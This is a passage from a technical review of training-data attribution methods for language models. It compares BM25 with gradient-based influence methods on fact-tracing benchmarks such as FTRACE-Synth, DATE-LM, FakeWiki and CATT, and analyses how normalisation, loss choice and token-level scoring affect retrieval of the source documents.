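Akyürek and colleagues built a synthetic dataset of 5,000 entities, each of which has a number instead of an ordinary name and appears in four forms. Entity 4, for instance, can be "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" or "entity-IV". They linked the entities at random using 37 relations from T-REx and paraphrased the relations. One query is "entity-3300 was written in ___", and its answer is "entity-CMXCVII", or entity 997. A training example stating this fact might call the first entity "MMMCCC-entity" and word the relation differently. mT5-base could not answer any of the queries at first, but answered 81% of them after fine-tuning.

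On this dataset BM25 lost its lead. Its MRR was 0.877, compared with 1.00 for TracIn and 0.996 for the model's embeddings. The gap was much wider in the top ten results, where 99.5% of TracIn's were correct but only 52.0% of BM25's. MRR doesn't reflect this weakness because it counts only the first correct example, and each query has 62 on average. If the four forms are equally common, about four of those 62 use the query's own form for both entities, and BM25 can find these easily. After that, it scores a correct example with one matching name about the same as an example of a different fact with one matching name.

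BM25's MRR was higher on FTRACE-Synth than on real facts, where it was 0.776. BM25 lost its lead because TracIn's score rose much more, from 0.624. FTRACE-Synth changed both the facts and the wording, so TracIn's rise could come from the new facts, which the model had to learn during fine-tuning, as easily as from the new wording.

TracIn's perfect score is also only an upper limit on how it would score on the full collection of 3.19 million examples. Each method again ranked a small candidate set, chosen as for FTRACE-TREx, and TracIn might have ranked some of the missing examples above the correct ones. This makes TracIn's win less convincing, although the small set made BM25's win on FTRACE-TREx more so.

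Examples that state other facts about the same entity but call it by a different name are the most likely to do so. BM25 would rarely rank these in its top 100, so few would have reached the candidate set. Returning random examples with the right answer scored 0.365 on FTRACE-Synth and 0.145 on FTRACE-TREx, which suggests that the synthetic candidate sets were easier.

### Swapped answers in DATE-LM

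For the fact-tracing task in DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues took short factual prompts with answers such as "Microsoft", "piano" and "Canada". In half of the training examples with a given answer, they replaced it with a particular wrong one, such as "Google" for "Microsoft". One altered example says that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created in Canada. They also added 3,000 unrelated facts, which brought the training set to 5,473 examples.

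The queries are prompts that were not used in training and for which the model gave the swapped answer in all five attempts. In the paper's example, the model gives Canada instead of Italy as the place where Pietro Ferrero died. A method succeeds if it ranks the altered examples highly.

Gradient methods mostly beat BM25 on this task. The table gives the best gradient method for each model and measure.

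| Model | BM25 MRR | Best gradient MRR | BM25 Recall@50 | Best gradient Recall@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.771 | 0.836 (gradient cosine) | 0.305 | 0.500 (LESS) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.683 | 0.881 (EK-FAC) | 0.236 | 0.584 (gradient cosine) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.826 | 0.991 (LESS) | 0.313 | 0.626 (gradient cosine) |

Jiao and colleagues' claim that the gradient methods consistently outperform the baselines is too strong. With Pythia-1B, three of the five gradient methods had a slightly lower MRR than BM25. With Llama-3.1-8B, the plain gradient dot product scored 0.303, far below BM25's 0.826. The Pythia-1B comparison also rests on few queries. The size of the training set implies about 275 held-out prompts, and the model gave the swapped answer to only 9.1% of them, which leaves at most about 25 queries. Moving the first correct document from second place to first for three of these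 queries would have closed the gap in MRR. The recall figures are better evidence for the gradient methods, since the best of them led by a wide margin with all three models.

It is less clear what this shows about wording. The paper's introduction describes the change as paraphrasing that breaks the lexical overlap, but the prompts keep their wording and only the answers change. The more important difference is in which sentences count as correct. The sentence about the cheese counts because it helped teach the model to say "Canada" where "Italy" belongs, even though it does not support the claim that Ferrero died in Canada.

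DATE-LM's answer key lists documents for their presumed influence, whereas FTRACE-TREx's lists documents that state the fact. The cheese and Ferrero share no name for BM25 to match, so it probably scores as well as it does because the altered examples contain the swapped answer, here "Canada". With Llama-3.1-8B, comparing the model's internal representations of the texts gave a Recall@50 of 0.625, almost the same as the best gradient method. BM25's low recall here may therefore have less to do with wording than with a target that only a method with access to the model can detect.

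### Rewritten articles and near misses

FTRACE-Synth and DATE-LM use very short texts, while *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tests source tracing on whole articles. Its dataset, FakeWiki, has 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places, artifacts and concepts. Language models wrote the articles, each at most 500 words long, and five questions per article with answers of at most five words.

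Li and colleagues then created three kinds of variant:

- a paraphrase, which keeps the facts and changes the wording
- an article on an unrelated topic with the five answers hidden inside it
- a near miss, which keeps the topic's name and most of the original wording but removes or alters the facts needed for the answers

They continued training nine models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on the FakeWiki text and then asked the models the questions. Some questions were plain. Others were placed in a role-play scenario or among irrelevant sentences, had content words replaced with unrelated ones, or were phrased indirectly and might need several steps of reasoning. A method had to find the source of each response, and it succeeded if its top ten results included any version of the source that kept the facts.

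This scoring rule makes the rewritten versions easier to handle than they sound. The original article remains alongside its paraphrase, so a method that fails to recognize the paraphrase can still succeed by finding the original. A near miss also has little effect on the score, because it takes up only one of the top ten places even if it ranks directly above the right article.

The only purely lexical method tested was MinHash, which estimates the share of short word sequences that two texts have in common. It found the source for at most 0.5% of responses in any condition, about as often as picking ten documents at random would. This is not good evidence about BM25, because MinHash measures almost no overlap between a five-word answer and a 500-word article, even if the article contains every word of the answer. MinHash also gives a rare name no more weight than a common phrase. BM25 is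 designed to handle both cases, since it corrects for document length and gives rare words more weight, but Li and colleagues tested neither BM25 nor any gradient method.

The other baselines compared text embeddings. Taking the best of the eleven baselines for each model and condition, the average success rate was:

| Type of question | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% |
| Role-play | 42.9% |
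| Replaced content words | 39.1% |
| Irrelevant sentences added | 36.7% |
| Indirect | 12.0% |

Changing how someone asks the question can therefore make methods that compare meanings fail, as well as those that compare words. Part of the drop may come from the responses, since a rambling or mistaken answer gives any retriever less useful information.

Results also depended heavily on which text the retriever received. For plain questions to Llama-3.1-8B, the embedding method BGE found the source 33.3% of the time when given the question and answer, but only 4.3% of the time when given the answer alone. A short answer may be just a date or place that could fit hundreds of articles, whereas the question usually names the invented topic. Replacing the content words reversed the order, with BGE finding the source 13.4% of the time from the question and answer and 37.3% from the answer alone.

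Li and colleagues also built two methods that use the model. SteerFuse represents each document by the average of the model's internal states as it processes the document, compares this with a representation of the answer, and combines the result with a text-embedding score. ScoringModel is a small network trained on examples to place a response close to its source and far from the near misses. Averaged over all models and conditions, ScoringModel succeeded 52.2% of the time and SteerFuse 42.3%, compared with 37.3% for the best baseline.

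ScoringModel had an advantage because it trained on the same kinds of near miss as those in the test, although for different articles. Still, a comparison of two of its versions suggests that the model's internal states add information that the text doesn't provide. On questions with replaced words, the version that used only internal states succeeded more than three times as often as the one that used only text embeddings, though the text version was the best on plain questions.

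Comparisons between models require more caution. With the same questions and articles, one embedding method succeeded on 77.1% of TinyLlama-1.1B's plain responses and 28.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Differences in the models' responses seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

### CATT: one change at a time

The Controlled Attribution Benchmark, or CATT, comes closest to isolating the effect of each change. Yu and colleagues invented facts, wrote documents that state them, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on many versions of the collection. The versions differed in how many documents stated each fact and whether the collection contained distractors.

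In the main task, each fact is about an invented function that returns the same value for any number. B07, for example, always returns V07. Yu and colleagues added both names to the model's vocabulary as new words, so the model could not have learned about them earlier. Another language model wrote the documents, which run from 109 to 170 words and come in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. A typical cheat sheet has a small table of inputs and results, a line of code and a short question and answer, all showing that B07 returns V07.

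The queries are worded differently from all of these, such as "The output of B07(42) is", with the answer V07. Yu and colleagues rejected any document that contained the phrase "the output of" and reserved the numbers from 1 to 100 for the queries. A model that answers correctly has therefore applied the fact to a new case instead of repeating a sentence. Without distractors, the models answered 89% of queries correctly when each fact had one document, and 100% when each fact had five or more.

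Every method ranked the entire collection, so CATT avoids FTRACE-Synth's uncertainty about missing candidates. If $N$ documents state a fact, Recall@N is the share of them that a method ranks in its top $N$. A random ranking would score 0.02 without distractors and 0.01 with them. The next table gives Recall@N for 50 facts, with the gradient methods' scores averaged over two or three training runs. EK-FAC is the influence-function approximation that Grosse and colleagues used for large language models.

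| Method | Distractors | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRAK | No | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| EK-FAC | No | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | No | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| BM25 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| TRAK | Yes | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | Yes | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
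| TracIn | Yes | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

These scores are for whole documents and use each method's standard loss. Yu and colleagues later raised many of them sharply by changing the loss and counting only the highest-scoring words.

TracIn had a perfect MRR on FTRACE-Synth but did poorly on CATT. With one document per fact and no distractors, it had only 50 CATT documents to rank and put the right one first for 11% of queries, so a large candidate set can't be the reason. The two tests differ in model and in many settings, but the most notable difference is in the text the loss covers. An FTRACE-Synth example is a short text in which the loss covers only the missing entities, while a CATT document has over a hundred words and the loss covers all of them. Most of the gradient from a CATT document is therefore unrelated to V07.

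### More documents per fact

As the number of documents per fact rises from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall falls from 0.88 to 0.07 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. BM25's recall stays at 1.00 because every added document contains the function's name.

When 50 documents state the same fact, a low influence score for each could be correct, since the model could learn the fact without any one of them. But recall depends on the order of the scores, not their size. A document about B07 could have a fiftieth of its former influence and still outrank every document about other functions, which should have almost none. The low recall means that documents about other functions often scored higher, and it is hard to see how they could have done more to teach the model that B07 returns V07.

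Compression accounts for part of TRAK's decline. The version of TRAK in the table, which compressed each gradient from about 130 million numbers to 4,000, fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with 50. A version that kept 126,976 numbers fell less, from 0.97 to 0.51.

Changing the number of documents per fact also changed how often each document was repeated in training. Yu and colleagues trained every model for about the same number of steps, so each document appeared 200 times in training when there was one per fact and only 4 times when there were 50. The decline could be partly due to this difference, as well as to repetition of the facts.

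They also varied the number of facts and concluded that it matters less than repetition or distractors. This holds for most methods but not clearly for EK-FAC. With ten documents per fact, its recall was 0.62 for 25 facts, 0.67 for 50 and 0.22 for 100. The drop between 50 and 100 facts is larger than the drop from increasing the documents per fact from 1 to 50.

### A distractor that copies the query

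The distractors in CATT are single lines that copy the form of the query and end in its answer, but name a function that no query asks about. For the query "The output of B07(42) is", whose answer is V07, a distractor might read "The output of A07(18) is V07". Yu and colleagues added one distractor for every document that states a fact.

Nearly all the gradient methods failed on this version. The best result among them, at any number of documents, was 0.23, from a form of TracIn that adjusts for gradient size. Yu and colleagues also compared correct documents with only the distractors written for the same query. Under every gradient method, a correct document had at best an even chance of ranking above such a distractor, compared with a 99% chance under BM25. Comparing the model's final representations did worst, ranking the distractors first essentially every time.

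BM25's rarity weights show why the distractors barely affect it. With 50 documents per fact, the collection has 5,000 documents, of which 50 contain "B07". By the formula that Akyürek and colleagues used, the weight of "B07" is $\log(5001/50)$, or about 4.6. The word "output" is in at least 2,500 documents, so its weight is at most 0.7, and "the", "of" and "is" have even lower weights. Matching these words therefore adds little to a distractor's score. "V07" has a weight of 3.9, but if the BM25 query includes the answer, the correct documents match "V07" too, and they rank higher because no distractor contains "B07".

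The number in the query may explain why BM25 missed some of the correct documents. Distractors use inputs from 1 to 100, so about 25 of them contain "42". This makes "42" slightly rarer than "B07", and BM25 gives it a weight of 5.3 even though it is irrelevant to the fact. Any distractor with 42 as its input scores for the match, whatever function it is about, and BM25's length correction favors a one-line document over one with 140 words.

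One could defend the gradient methods by arguing that the distractors did influence the model, since they train it to produce V07 after "The output of" some function "is". When Yu and colleagues looked at wrong answers from some of their models, every one was a function name where a value belonged. A line that shows a value in this position might well help prevent such errors.

However, the models' accuracy ranged from 78% to 99% with the distractors in the collection, depending on the number of documents, and was 100% without them in all but one case. The changes to the loss and to how words were counted also enabled several gradient methods to find nearly all the correct documents despite the distractors. So the gradients contained the information that separates B07's documents from the imitations, but the standard scores didn't reflect it.

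### Ordinary words in place of invented names

BM25 does just as well on CATT's other task, which uses ordinary English rather than function names like B07, which are an unusually easy target for BM25. Each fact in this task is a rule for sorting a kind of object into one of two queues, Cedar or Birch. For travel luggage, for example, a suitcase goes to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar otherwise. The documents list eight worked cases and then state the rule, in one of up to 28 phrasings.

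A query describes an object that the documents never name. For example, it might ask where to send a valise that is torn and heavy, has a red strap and is not locked. No document shows this combination of properties or has the same form as the question. BM25 still scored 1.00 at every number of documents per fact. Each rule has its own set of property words, so BM25 can find the luggage documents from "torn", "strap" and "locked".

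No gradient method scored above 0.32 on this task. The models' uncertainty may have contributed to these low scores, because with three documents per rule they answered only 69% of the queries correctly, when guessing would give 50%. But with 50 documents per rule they answered 96% correctly, and EK-FAC, the best gradient method on average, had a recall of 0.12.

CATT differs greatly from ordinary training. The model learns one narrow kind of fact from a few hundred or a few thousand documents and loses much of its general ability. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 49.5% to 31.5% after training on the functions, and to 19.7% with the distractors included. Gradients in a model changed this much may not behave like those in a model that has learned the same fact from 365 million web passages.

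### Which changes of wording hurt BM25

BM25 can tolerate a lot of rewording. In CATT, changing the style of the document, the phrasing of the fact and the form of the question did not hurt its performance, and neither did replacing "suitcase" with "valise". These changes all leave the query and the correct documents with at least a few distinctive words in common.

BM25 does worse when the distinctive words change. When each entity had several names, BM25 still ranked a correct document near the top, but about half of its top ten results were wrong. In DATE-LM, where the query and the correct documents may have different subjects, its top 50 results included less than a third of the correct documents. A paraphrase that keeps the names is therefore a weak test of BM25, even if it looks very different to a reader.

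A harder test for BM25 would use distractors that keep the name in the query but leave out the fact. CATT's distractors keep the query's phrasing but change the name, which makes them the easiest kind for BM25 to reject. FakeWiki's near misses are the harder kind, but nobody has reported BM25's score on them. Yu and colleagues say the field needs datasets in which shared words are not a reliable shortcut.

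Shared wording can explain BM25's high scores, but not the gradient methods' low scores on CATT. Their recall is low in absolute terms, even though the model demonstrably learned the tested facts and only the listed documents state them. Removing the shared wording would lower BM25's score without raising theirs.

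## Ablations that show where gradient scores lose the fact

On CATT, gradient methods often ranked the only documents that stated a fact below documents about something else, so some of their poor results must come from errors in how they score documents. Several teams have looked for the causes with ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method and test it again. A few of these changes have large effects. One raises the simplest gradient method's recall on CATT from 0.07 to 0.99.

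### Large gradients

The dot product of two gradients depends on their magnitudes as well as their directions. Long documents and odd ones that the model predicts badly tend to have large gradients, so they can score highly for many unrelated queries.

Suppose a model has two parameters and a query has the gradient (2, 1). A short sentence that states the fact has the gradient (1, 1), and a long page of boilerplate has (0, 10). Their dot products with the query's gradient are 3 and 10, so the boilerplate ranks first. Unit normalisation divides each gradient by its length, which turns the dot product into the cosine of the angle between them. The sentence then scores 0.95 and the boilerplate 0.45.

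When Chang and colleagues ranked the 19.6 million T-REx sentences by a plain gradient dot product, the MRR was 0.064. Unit normalisation alone raised it to 0.266. The effect was larger on C4, where passages can be up to 2,048 tokens long. Normalisation raised the MRR there from 0.003 to 0.252, and without it the top results were often long and irrelevant. Akyürek and colleagues found that leaving out normalisation lowered TracIn's MRR by 0.329 with checkpoints from the model's original training, but by only 0.034 with checkpoints from fine-tuning, which is within the margin of error.

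Normalisation favours documents that change the query's loss a lot relative to how much they change the model overall, and those are likely to be about the query's subject. It also seems to improve the estimate of influence. Chang and colleagues found that the documents it selected raised the answer's probability more when the model trained on them, which suggests that much of what normalisation removes is error.

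Normalisation can also lower the rank of a long document that states the fact. Suppose the sentence with the gradient (1, 1) is part of a page whose other text contributes (4, −8). That contribution has a dot product of zero with the query's gradient, so the page still scores 3 before normalisation. But the page's total gradient is (5, −7), and its cosine with the query's gradient is only 0.16, below the boilerplate's 0.45.

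Normalisation also doesn't help with repetition, because a page that repeats one line fifty times has a gradient in roughly the same direction as the line itself. One of Chang and colleagues' queries asked what language "Présent" is in, and the model answered "English". TrackStar's third-ranked passage for this answer was a website notice, repeated many times, that an entry was available only in English and various other languages.

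### What all the queries have in common

Benchmark queries share templates, such as "is located in the following country:". Part of each query's gradient comes from the template, and documents with similar phrasing match that part whatever they are about.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, measured how strongly a text's form affects its gradient. They rewrote questions from each of five benchmarks, including trivia, mathematics and code, in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and JSON (a structured data format). They then calculated the average cosines between the answers' gradients, correcting for noise in individual gradients. The cosine was about 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same answer format, but about zero for the same benchmark in two different kinds of format. The pattern held across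 eight models, and shared answer words could not have caused it directly, because they left out the layers that represent individual words.

This affects LESS in practice, one of the gradient methods in DATE-LM, which was designed for choosing training data. When Kim and colleagues used LESS to select data for a multiple-choice benchmark, they found that single-letter answers' share of the selection was 3.7 times their share of the original pool. However, these experiments compared whole benchmarks, in which most pairs of questions concern different facts. They show that the format makes up a large part of a gradient, but they don't show that gradients fail to reflect a shared fact.

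Every answer in FTRACE-TREx ends with the same end-of-sequence marker, and including this one token in the loss lowered TracIn's MRR by 0.248 with checkpoints from the original training. At that stage, the model had learned to fill in several blanks at a time, so it probably gave the marker a low probability after a single answer. Every example's gradient would then have had a large component unrelated to its fact. With the fine-tuned checkpoints, including the marker did not lower MRR.

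Some parameters also have large gradients for almost any text and can dominate a dot product. To counter this, Akyürek and colleagues normalised each block of parameters separately and rescaled the gradients using records from the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Their optimiser, Adafactor, keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and takes smaller steps where that average is high. Rescaling the gradients in the same way brings them closer to the steps taken in training. Without this rescaling, TracIn's MRR fell by 0.072 with the original checkpoints.

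TrackStar combines normalisation with corrections for scale and for shared directions. It scores a document $z$ for a query $q$ by

$$\text{score}(z,q)=\frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert},\qquad G(x)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(x,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}.$$

Here $V$ holds the optimiser's average squared gradient for each parameter, and dividing by $\sqrt V$ puts the parameters' gradients on similar scales. $P$ is a random projection that compresses each gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536 while roughly preserving dot products. $R$ records which directions are common in the compressed gradients of a set of texts, and multiplying by $R^{-1/2}$ shrinks those directions. The document and query gradients both get the factor $R^{-1/2}$, so their dot product contains $R^{-1}$, which takes the place of the inverse Hessian in an influence function.

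Earlier methods computed $R$ from the training documents. Chang and colleagues found that the results still included many documents that merely imitated the query template. A template's exact phrasing is rare in the training data, so a matrix computed from that data does little to shrink its direction, yet the phrasing occurs in every query for the relation. They therefore mixed in a matrix computed from the queries:

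$$R=\lambda R_{\text{queries}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{documents}}.$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.90 for T-REx and 0.99 for C4 so that the mixture shrinks the roughly 1,000 directions most common among the queries.

This can change a ranking. Suppose, for example, that the first component of a gradient comes from the template and the second from the fact. The query has the gradient (4, 1). A document that states the fact in different words has (1, 1), and a document that uses the template for another fact has (4, 0). Their cosines with the query are 0.86 and 0.97, so the wrong document ranks first. If the matrix divides the first component by 4, the query becomes (1, 1) and the documents become (0.25, 1) and (1, 0). The right document still scores 0.86, but the wrong one now scores 0.71.

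The next table gives Chang and colleagues' ablations on the T-REx sentences with the 8-billion-parameter model. Recall@10 is the share of facts with at least one supporting sentence in the top ten.

| Unit normalisation | Optimiser correction | Matrix $R$ | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | None | 0.064 | 0.114 |
| Yes | No | None | 0.266 | 0.358 |
| Yes | No | Documents | 0.290 | 0.399 |
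| Yes | Yes | None | 0.300 | 0.413 |
| Yes | Yes | Documents | 0.295 | 0.406 |
| Yes | Yes | Mixed (TrackStar) | 0.365 | 0.496 |

The optimiser correction and the document matrix each improve results slightly over normalisation alone. Using both is no better than using one, probably because they approximate the same curvature. The mixed matrix adds 0.070 to the MRR, and on C4 it raised the MRR from 0.252 to 0.338.

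The mixed matrix requires a set of similar queries, though. Someone tracing a single answer may not have such a set and would then have to use the document matrix, which scored 0.295 on this test.

### Layers, checkpoints and compression

Some layers of a model may deal with grammar rather than facts, and their gradients could add noise to a fact-tracing score. Akyürek and colleagues therefore tried TracIn on different sets of layers. It worked best with only the embedding layer, which converts each token into a list of numbers for the rest of the network to process. This surprised them because most earlier work had used only the last layer.

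The embedding table has one row per token. In a model like mT5, which uses a separate table for its output, a text's gradient is zero in the row of any token that the text does not contain. The dot product of two embedding gradients is therefore a sum over the tokens that the texts share:

$$\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(q)=\sum_{t\,\in\,z\,\cap\,q} g_t(z)\cdot g_t(q),$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of token $t$'s row. A BM25 score is also a sum over shared words, but it weights each word mainly by its rarity. TracIn weights each token by how similarly the document and the query would change its row. If a document has no tokens in common with the query, its score from this layer is zero, even if it states the fact.

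TracIn's best results may therefore owe something to the same word matching that helps BM25. If so, they overstate how much information the gradients provide about the model's learning. But Akyürek and colleagues point out that an embedding gradient also depends on context, because it passes back through every other layer first. The row for "Leighton" could have quite different gradients in a sentence about piano music and in one about a school. The researchers did not measure how much word overlap and context each contribute to the score.

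TrackStar leaves out the embedding layer, so this direct form of word matching cannot contribute to its score. Chang and colleagues do not report a version that includes it, so it is unclear whether adding the layer would bring TrackStar closer to BM25.

The number of checkpoints matters less. TracIn's MRR was 0.624 with three checkpoints from the original training and between 0.548 and 0.630 with just one of them. Park and colleagues found that TRAK does not need many separate training runs either. With 100 checkpoints of an image classifier, TRAK did nearly as well when they came from 5 runs as when they came from 100. (This test measured how well TRAK predicted the outputs of retrained models, not how well it traced facts.)

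Compression may explain some of TrackStar's deficit with the largest model. At 65,536 numbers per gradient, TrackStar's MRR had begun to level off for the models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, but it was still rising for the 8-billion-parameter model. Chang and colleagues stopped there because the compressed gradients for C4 already took up 87 terabytes. But compression is not the main problem on CATT, where the plain dot product had an average recall of only 0.07 even with uncompressed gradients.

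### Confident predictions have almost no gradient

Saturation shrinks the gradients of documents that the model has learned well, which likely include the documents it learned the fact from.

The size of the effect follows from the loss formula. For a token with probability $p$, the ordinary loss, called cross-entropy, is $L=-\log p$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla L=-\frac{\nabla p}{p}.$$

The negative log-odds, which Yu and colleagues tried as an alternative, is $M=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-\log p+\log(1-p)$. Its gradient is

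$$\nabla M=-\frac{\nabla p}{p}-\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}=-\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}.$$

Comparing the two gives

$$\nabla L=(1-p)\,\nabla M.$$

The cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. It is half as long as the log-odds gradient at $p=0.5$ and a hundredth as long at $p=0.99$.

Suppose a model has learned the invented sentence "The botanist Ilse Varnholt came from Graz, where her father kept bees," and gives "Graz" a probability of 0.99 and "bees" 0.5. If the two words' log-odds gradients are equally long, "bees" has fifty times as much weight as "Graz" in the sentence's cross-entropy gradient, but the same weight in its log-odds gradient.

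The log-odds gradient does not vanish in the same way. Yu and colleagues prove that its gradient with respect to the scores the model gives each possible next token always has a length between 1 and about 1.41. The gradient with respect to the parameters could still be small for other reasons.

The choice of loss matters mainly for documents. If the answer to a query is a single token, the factor $1-p$ rescales the whole query gradient and leaves the ranking unchanged. A document has many tokens with different probabilities, so the factor changes which tokens contribute most to its gradient.

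On CATT without distractors, replacing the documents' cross-entropy gradients with log-odds gradients raised the plain dot product's recall from 0.07 to 0.99, averaged over the different numbers of documents per fact. EK-FAC's recall rose from 0.59 to 1.00 with the same curvature estimate.

CATT is an extreme case of saturation, because its models trained on each document 4 to 200 times. In the dataset with distractors, the average of $1-p$ over a correct document's tokens was about 0.008. The evidence from ordinary training is less direct. Chang and colleagues found that fewer of TrackStar's top passages supported a fact when it was very common in C4. For the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country of origin, for example, the top passage was about an orchestra from Amsterdam. They suggest that the model learned common facts early in training, so the relevant gradients had become small by the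 final checkpoint. Vague queries such as "City is located in the following country" also contributed to the drop.

### Scoring a few tokens instead of the whole document

A document's gradient is the sum or average of its tokens' gradients, so many gradient scores can be split into one part per token. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes a software library for tracing predictions to training data, gives this decomposition for the plain dot product, EK-FAC, and its simpler relative K-FAC. Each token's part shows where in the document the score comes from, but it is not the effect of deleting the token, because the token's gradient also depends on the text before it.

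On CATT, only a small part of a document's score came from the tokens that express the fact. Yu and colleagues looked at the ten highest-scoring positions in each document under the plain dot product. With cross-entropy and no distractors, the answer (such as V07) appeared there between 0.2 and 1.3 times as often as it would by chance. With log-odds, it appeared 5 to 11 times as often.

They then scored each document by the average of its ten highest token scores. The table below shows how both changes affect recall, averaged over the numbers of documents per fact. The version of TrackStar here lacks the optimiser correction and the mixed matrix.

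| Task and method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Functions** (BM25: 1.00) | | | | |
| Dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| **Functions with distractors** (BM25: 0.96) | | | | |
| Dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
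| EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| TrackStar | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| **Sorting rules** (BM25: 1.00) | | | | |
| Dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| TrackStar | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

With both changes, EK-FAC and the dot product find nearly every correct document on the function task and slightly outperform BM25 when there are distractors. A compressed form of TracIn also reaches 0.99 there.

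Yu and colleagues attribute the standard scores' failure to dilution, in which averaging over a document lets many irrelevant tokens outweigh a few useful ones. The table suggests that dilution explains only part of the failure. Without distractors, all the documents are of similar length, and averaging over every token does almost no harm once the gradients use log-odds.

Much of the problem with distractors is that they are short, at about 12 tokens compared with about 240 for a correct document. Suppose ten tokens in the correct document each score 1 and the rest score 0, while every token in the distractor scores 0.2. The distractor ranks higher by average score (0.2 vs. 0.04), but the correct document ranks higher by total score (10 vs. 2.4) and by the average of the top ten tokens (1 vs. 0.2). Summing the log-odds scores instead of averaging them raised the dot product's recall from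 0.05 to 0.85 and EK-FAC's from 0.18 to 0.99. Choosing the top ten tokens raised recall further, but most of the gain came from summing.

TrackStar's results did not recover with distractors. Yu and colleagues suspect, but have not verified, that unit normalisation is the cause. A short document probably has a small gradient, so dividing that gradient by its norm gives the document a high weight, and selecting tokens afterwards does not remove it. Unit normalisation greatly improves results on long web passages, but if they are right, it makes results worse when the misleading documents are single lines.

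The sorting rules remained much harder. EK-FAC had the best average of any gradient method, 0.55, but its scores ranged from 0.87 with five documents per rule to 0.20 with thirty. With thirty documents per rule, the models answered 90% of queries correctly, so failure to learn the rules can't explain the score of 0.20.

One likely reason for the difference between the tasks is that the answer helps identify the correct documents only in the function task. Each function has its own value, so without distractors, V07 appears only in the documents about B07, and a gradient score can find them all by crediting any document that trains the model to produce V07. The distractors also contain V07, but only once each, while a correct document repeats it in several examples. In the sorting task, every document contains both possible answers, Cedar and Birch, so the answer does not distinguish one rule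 from another. In one case, however, log-odds gradients shifted the highest scores from item names to queue names, and one correct document rose from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12. If this explanation is right, the near-perfect scores for functions partly reflect an easy cue, much as BM25's do.

The choice of ten tokens is also arbitrary. Results for functions were similar across a range of small numbers, but the sorting rules did better with more tokens. Someone tracing a real fact has no ground truth for choosing the number.

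### Why dropping the confidence factor helped in one test and hurt in another

Chang and colleagues had also tried log-odds gradients and found they made almost no difference. In a version of TrackStar without the mixed matrix, the MRR was 0.295 with cross-entropy and 0.293 with log-odds. This seems to contradict the results on CATT.

The test didn't remove the effect of confidence. Chang and colleagues wanted to estimate a document's effect on the loss, so after taking the log-odds gradient of each token, they multiplied it by $1-p$ (ignoring the sign). As the derivation above shows, this gives exactly the cross-entropy gradient. The two versions are the same score calculated in two ways, so comparing them can't show what would happen without the $1-p$ factor. The difference of 0.002 presumably comes from details of the computation.

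Their results for TRAK are more informative. TRAK approximates the network with a logistic regression, a simple classifier, whose inputs are log-odds gradients. In a logistic regression, the effect of removing an example is roughly proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, because examples it already predicts confidently have little influence on it. TRAK therefore multiplies each score by this factor. An image with one label has a single $p$, but a document has one for every token, so TRAK uses their average.

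A single factor for the whole document cannot replace separate factors for each token. Suppose a document has two tokens. The first is a predictable "of" with $p=0.99$, and its log-odds gradient has a dot product of 10 with the query. The second is an informative name with $p=0.2$ and a dot product of 5. With a factor for each token, "of" contributes 0.1 and the name contributes 4, so the name provides nearly all of the score. With one factor of 0.405 for the whole document, "of" contributes about 4 and the name about 2, so "of" provides two thirds of the score.

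Chang and colleagues found that applying the factor per document instead of per token reduced TRAK's MRR on the T-REx sentences from 0.122 to 0.001. The per-document factor varied only between 0.6 and 1.0, and they report that it had little effect. The drop came from leaving out the per-token factors, so this comparison comes close to testing plain log-odds gradients, and its result is the opposite of CATT's.

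Several differences could explain this. TRAK has no unit normalisation, so large gradients were already distorting its scores. It also had to rank 19.6 million sentences, while CATT never has more than 10,000 documents. Perhaps most important, the factor $1-p$ suppresses any token the model predicts confidently. This is useful in ordinary text, where grammar makes many tokens predictable. On CATT, the model has memorised the documents, so the factor suppresses the fact as well. Neither study tried log-odds gradients with unit normalisation on a large corpus, so it is unclear whether CATT's gains would carry over to ordinary training.

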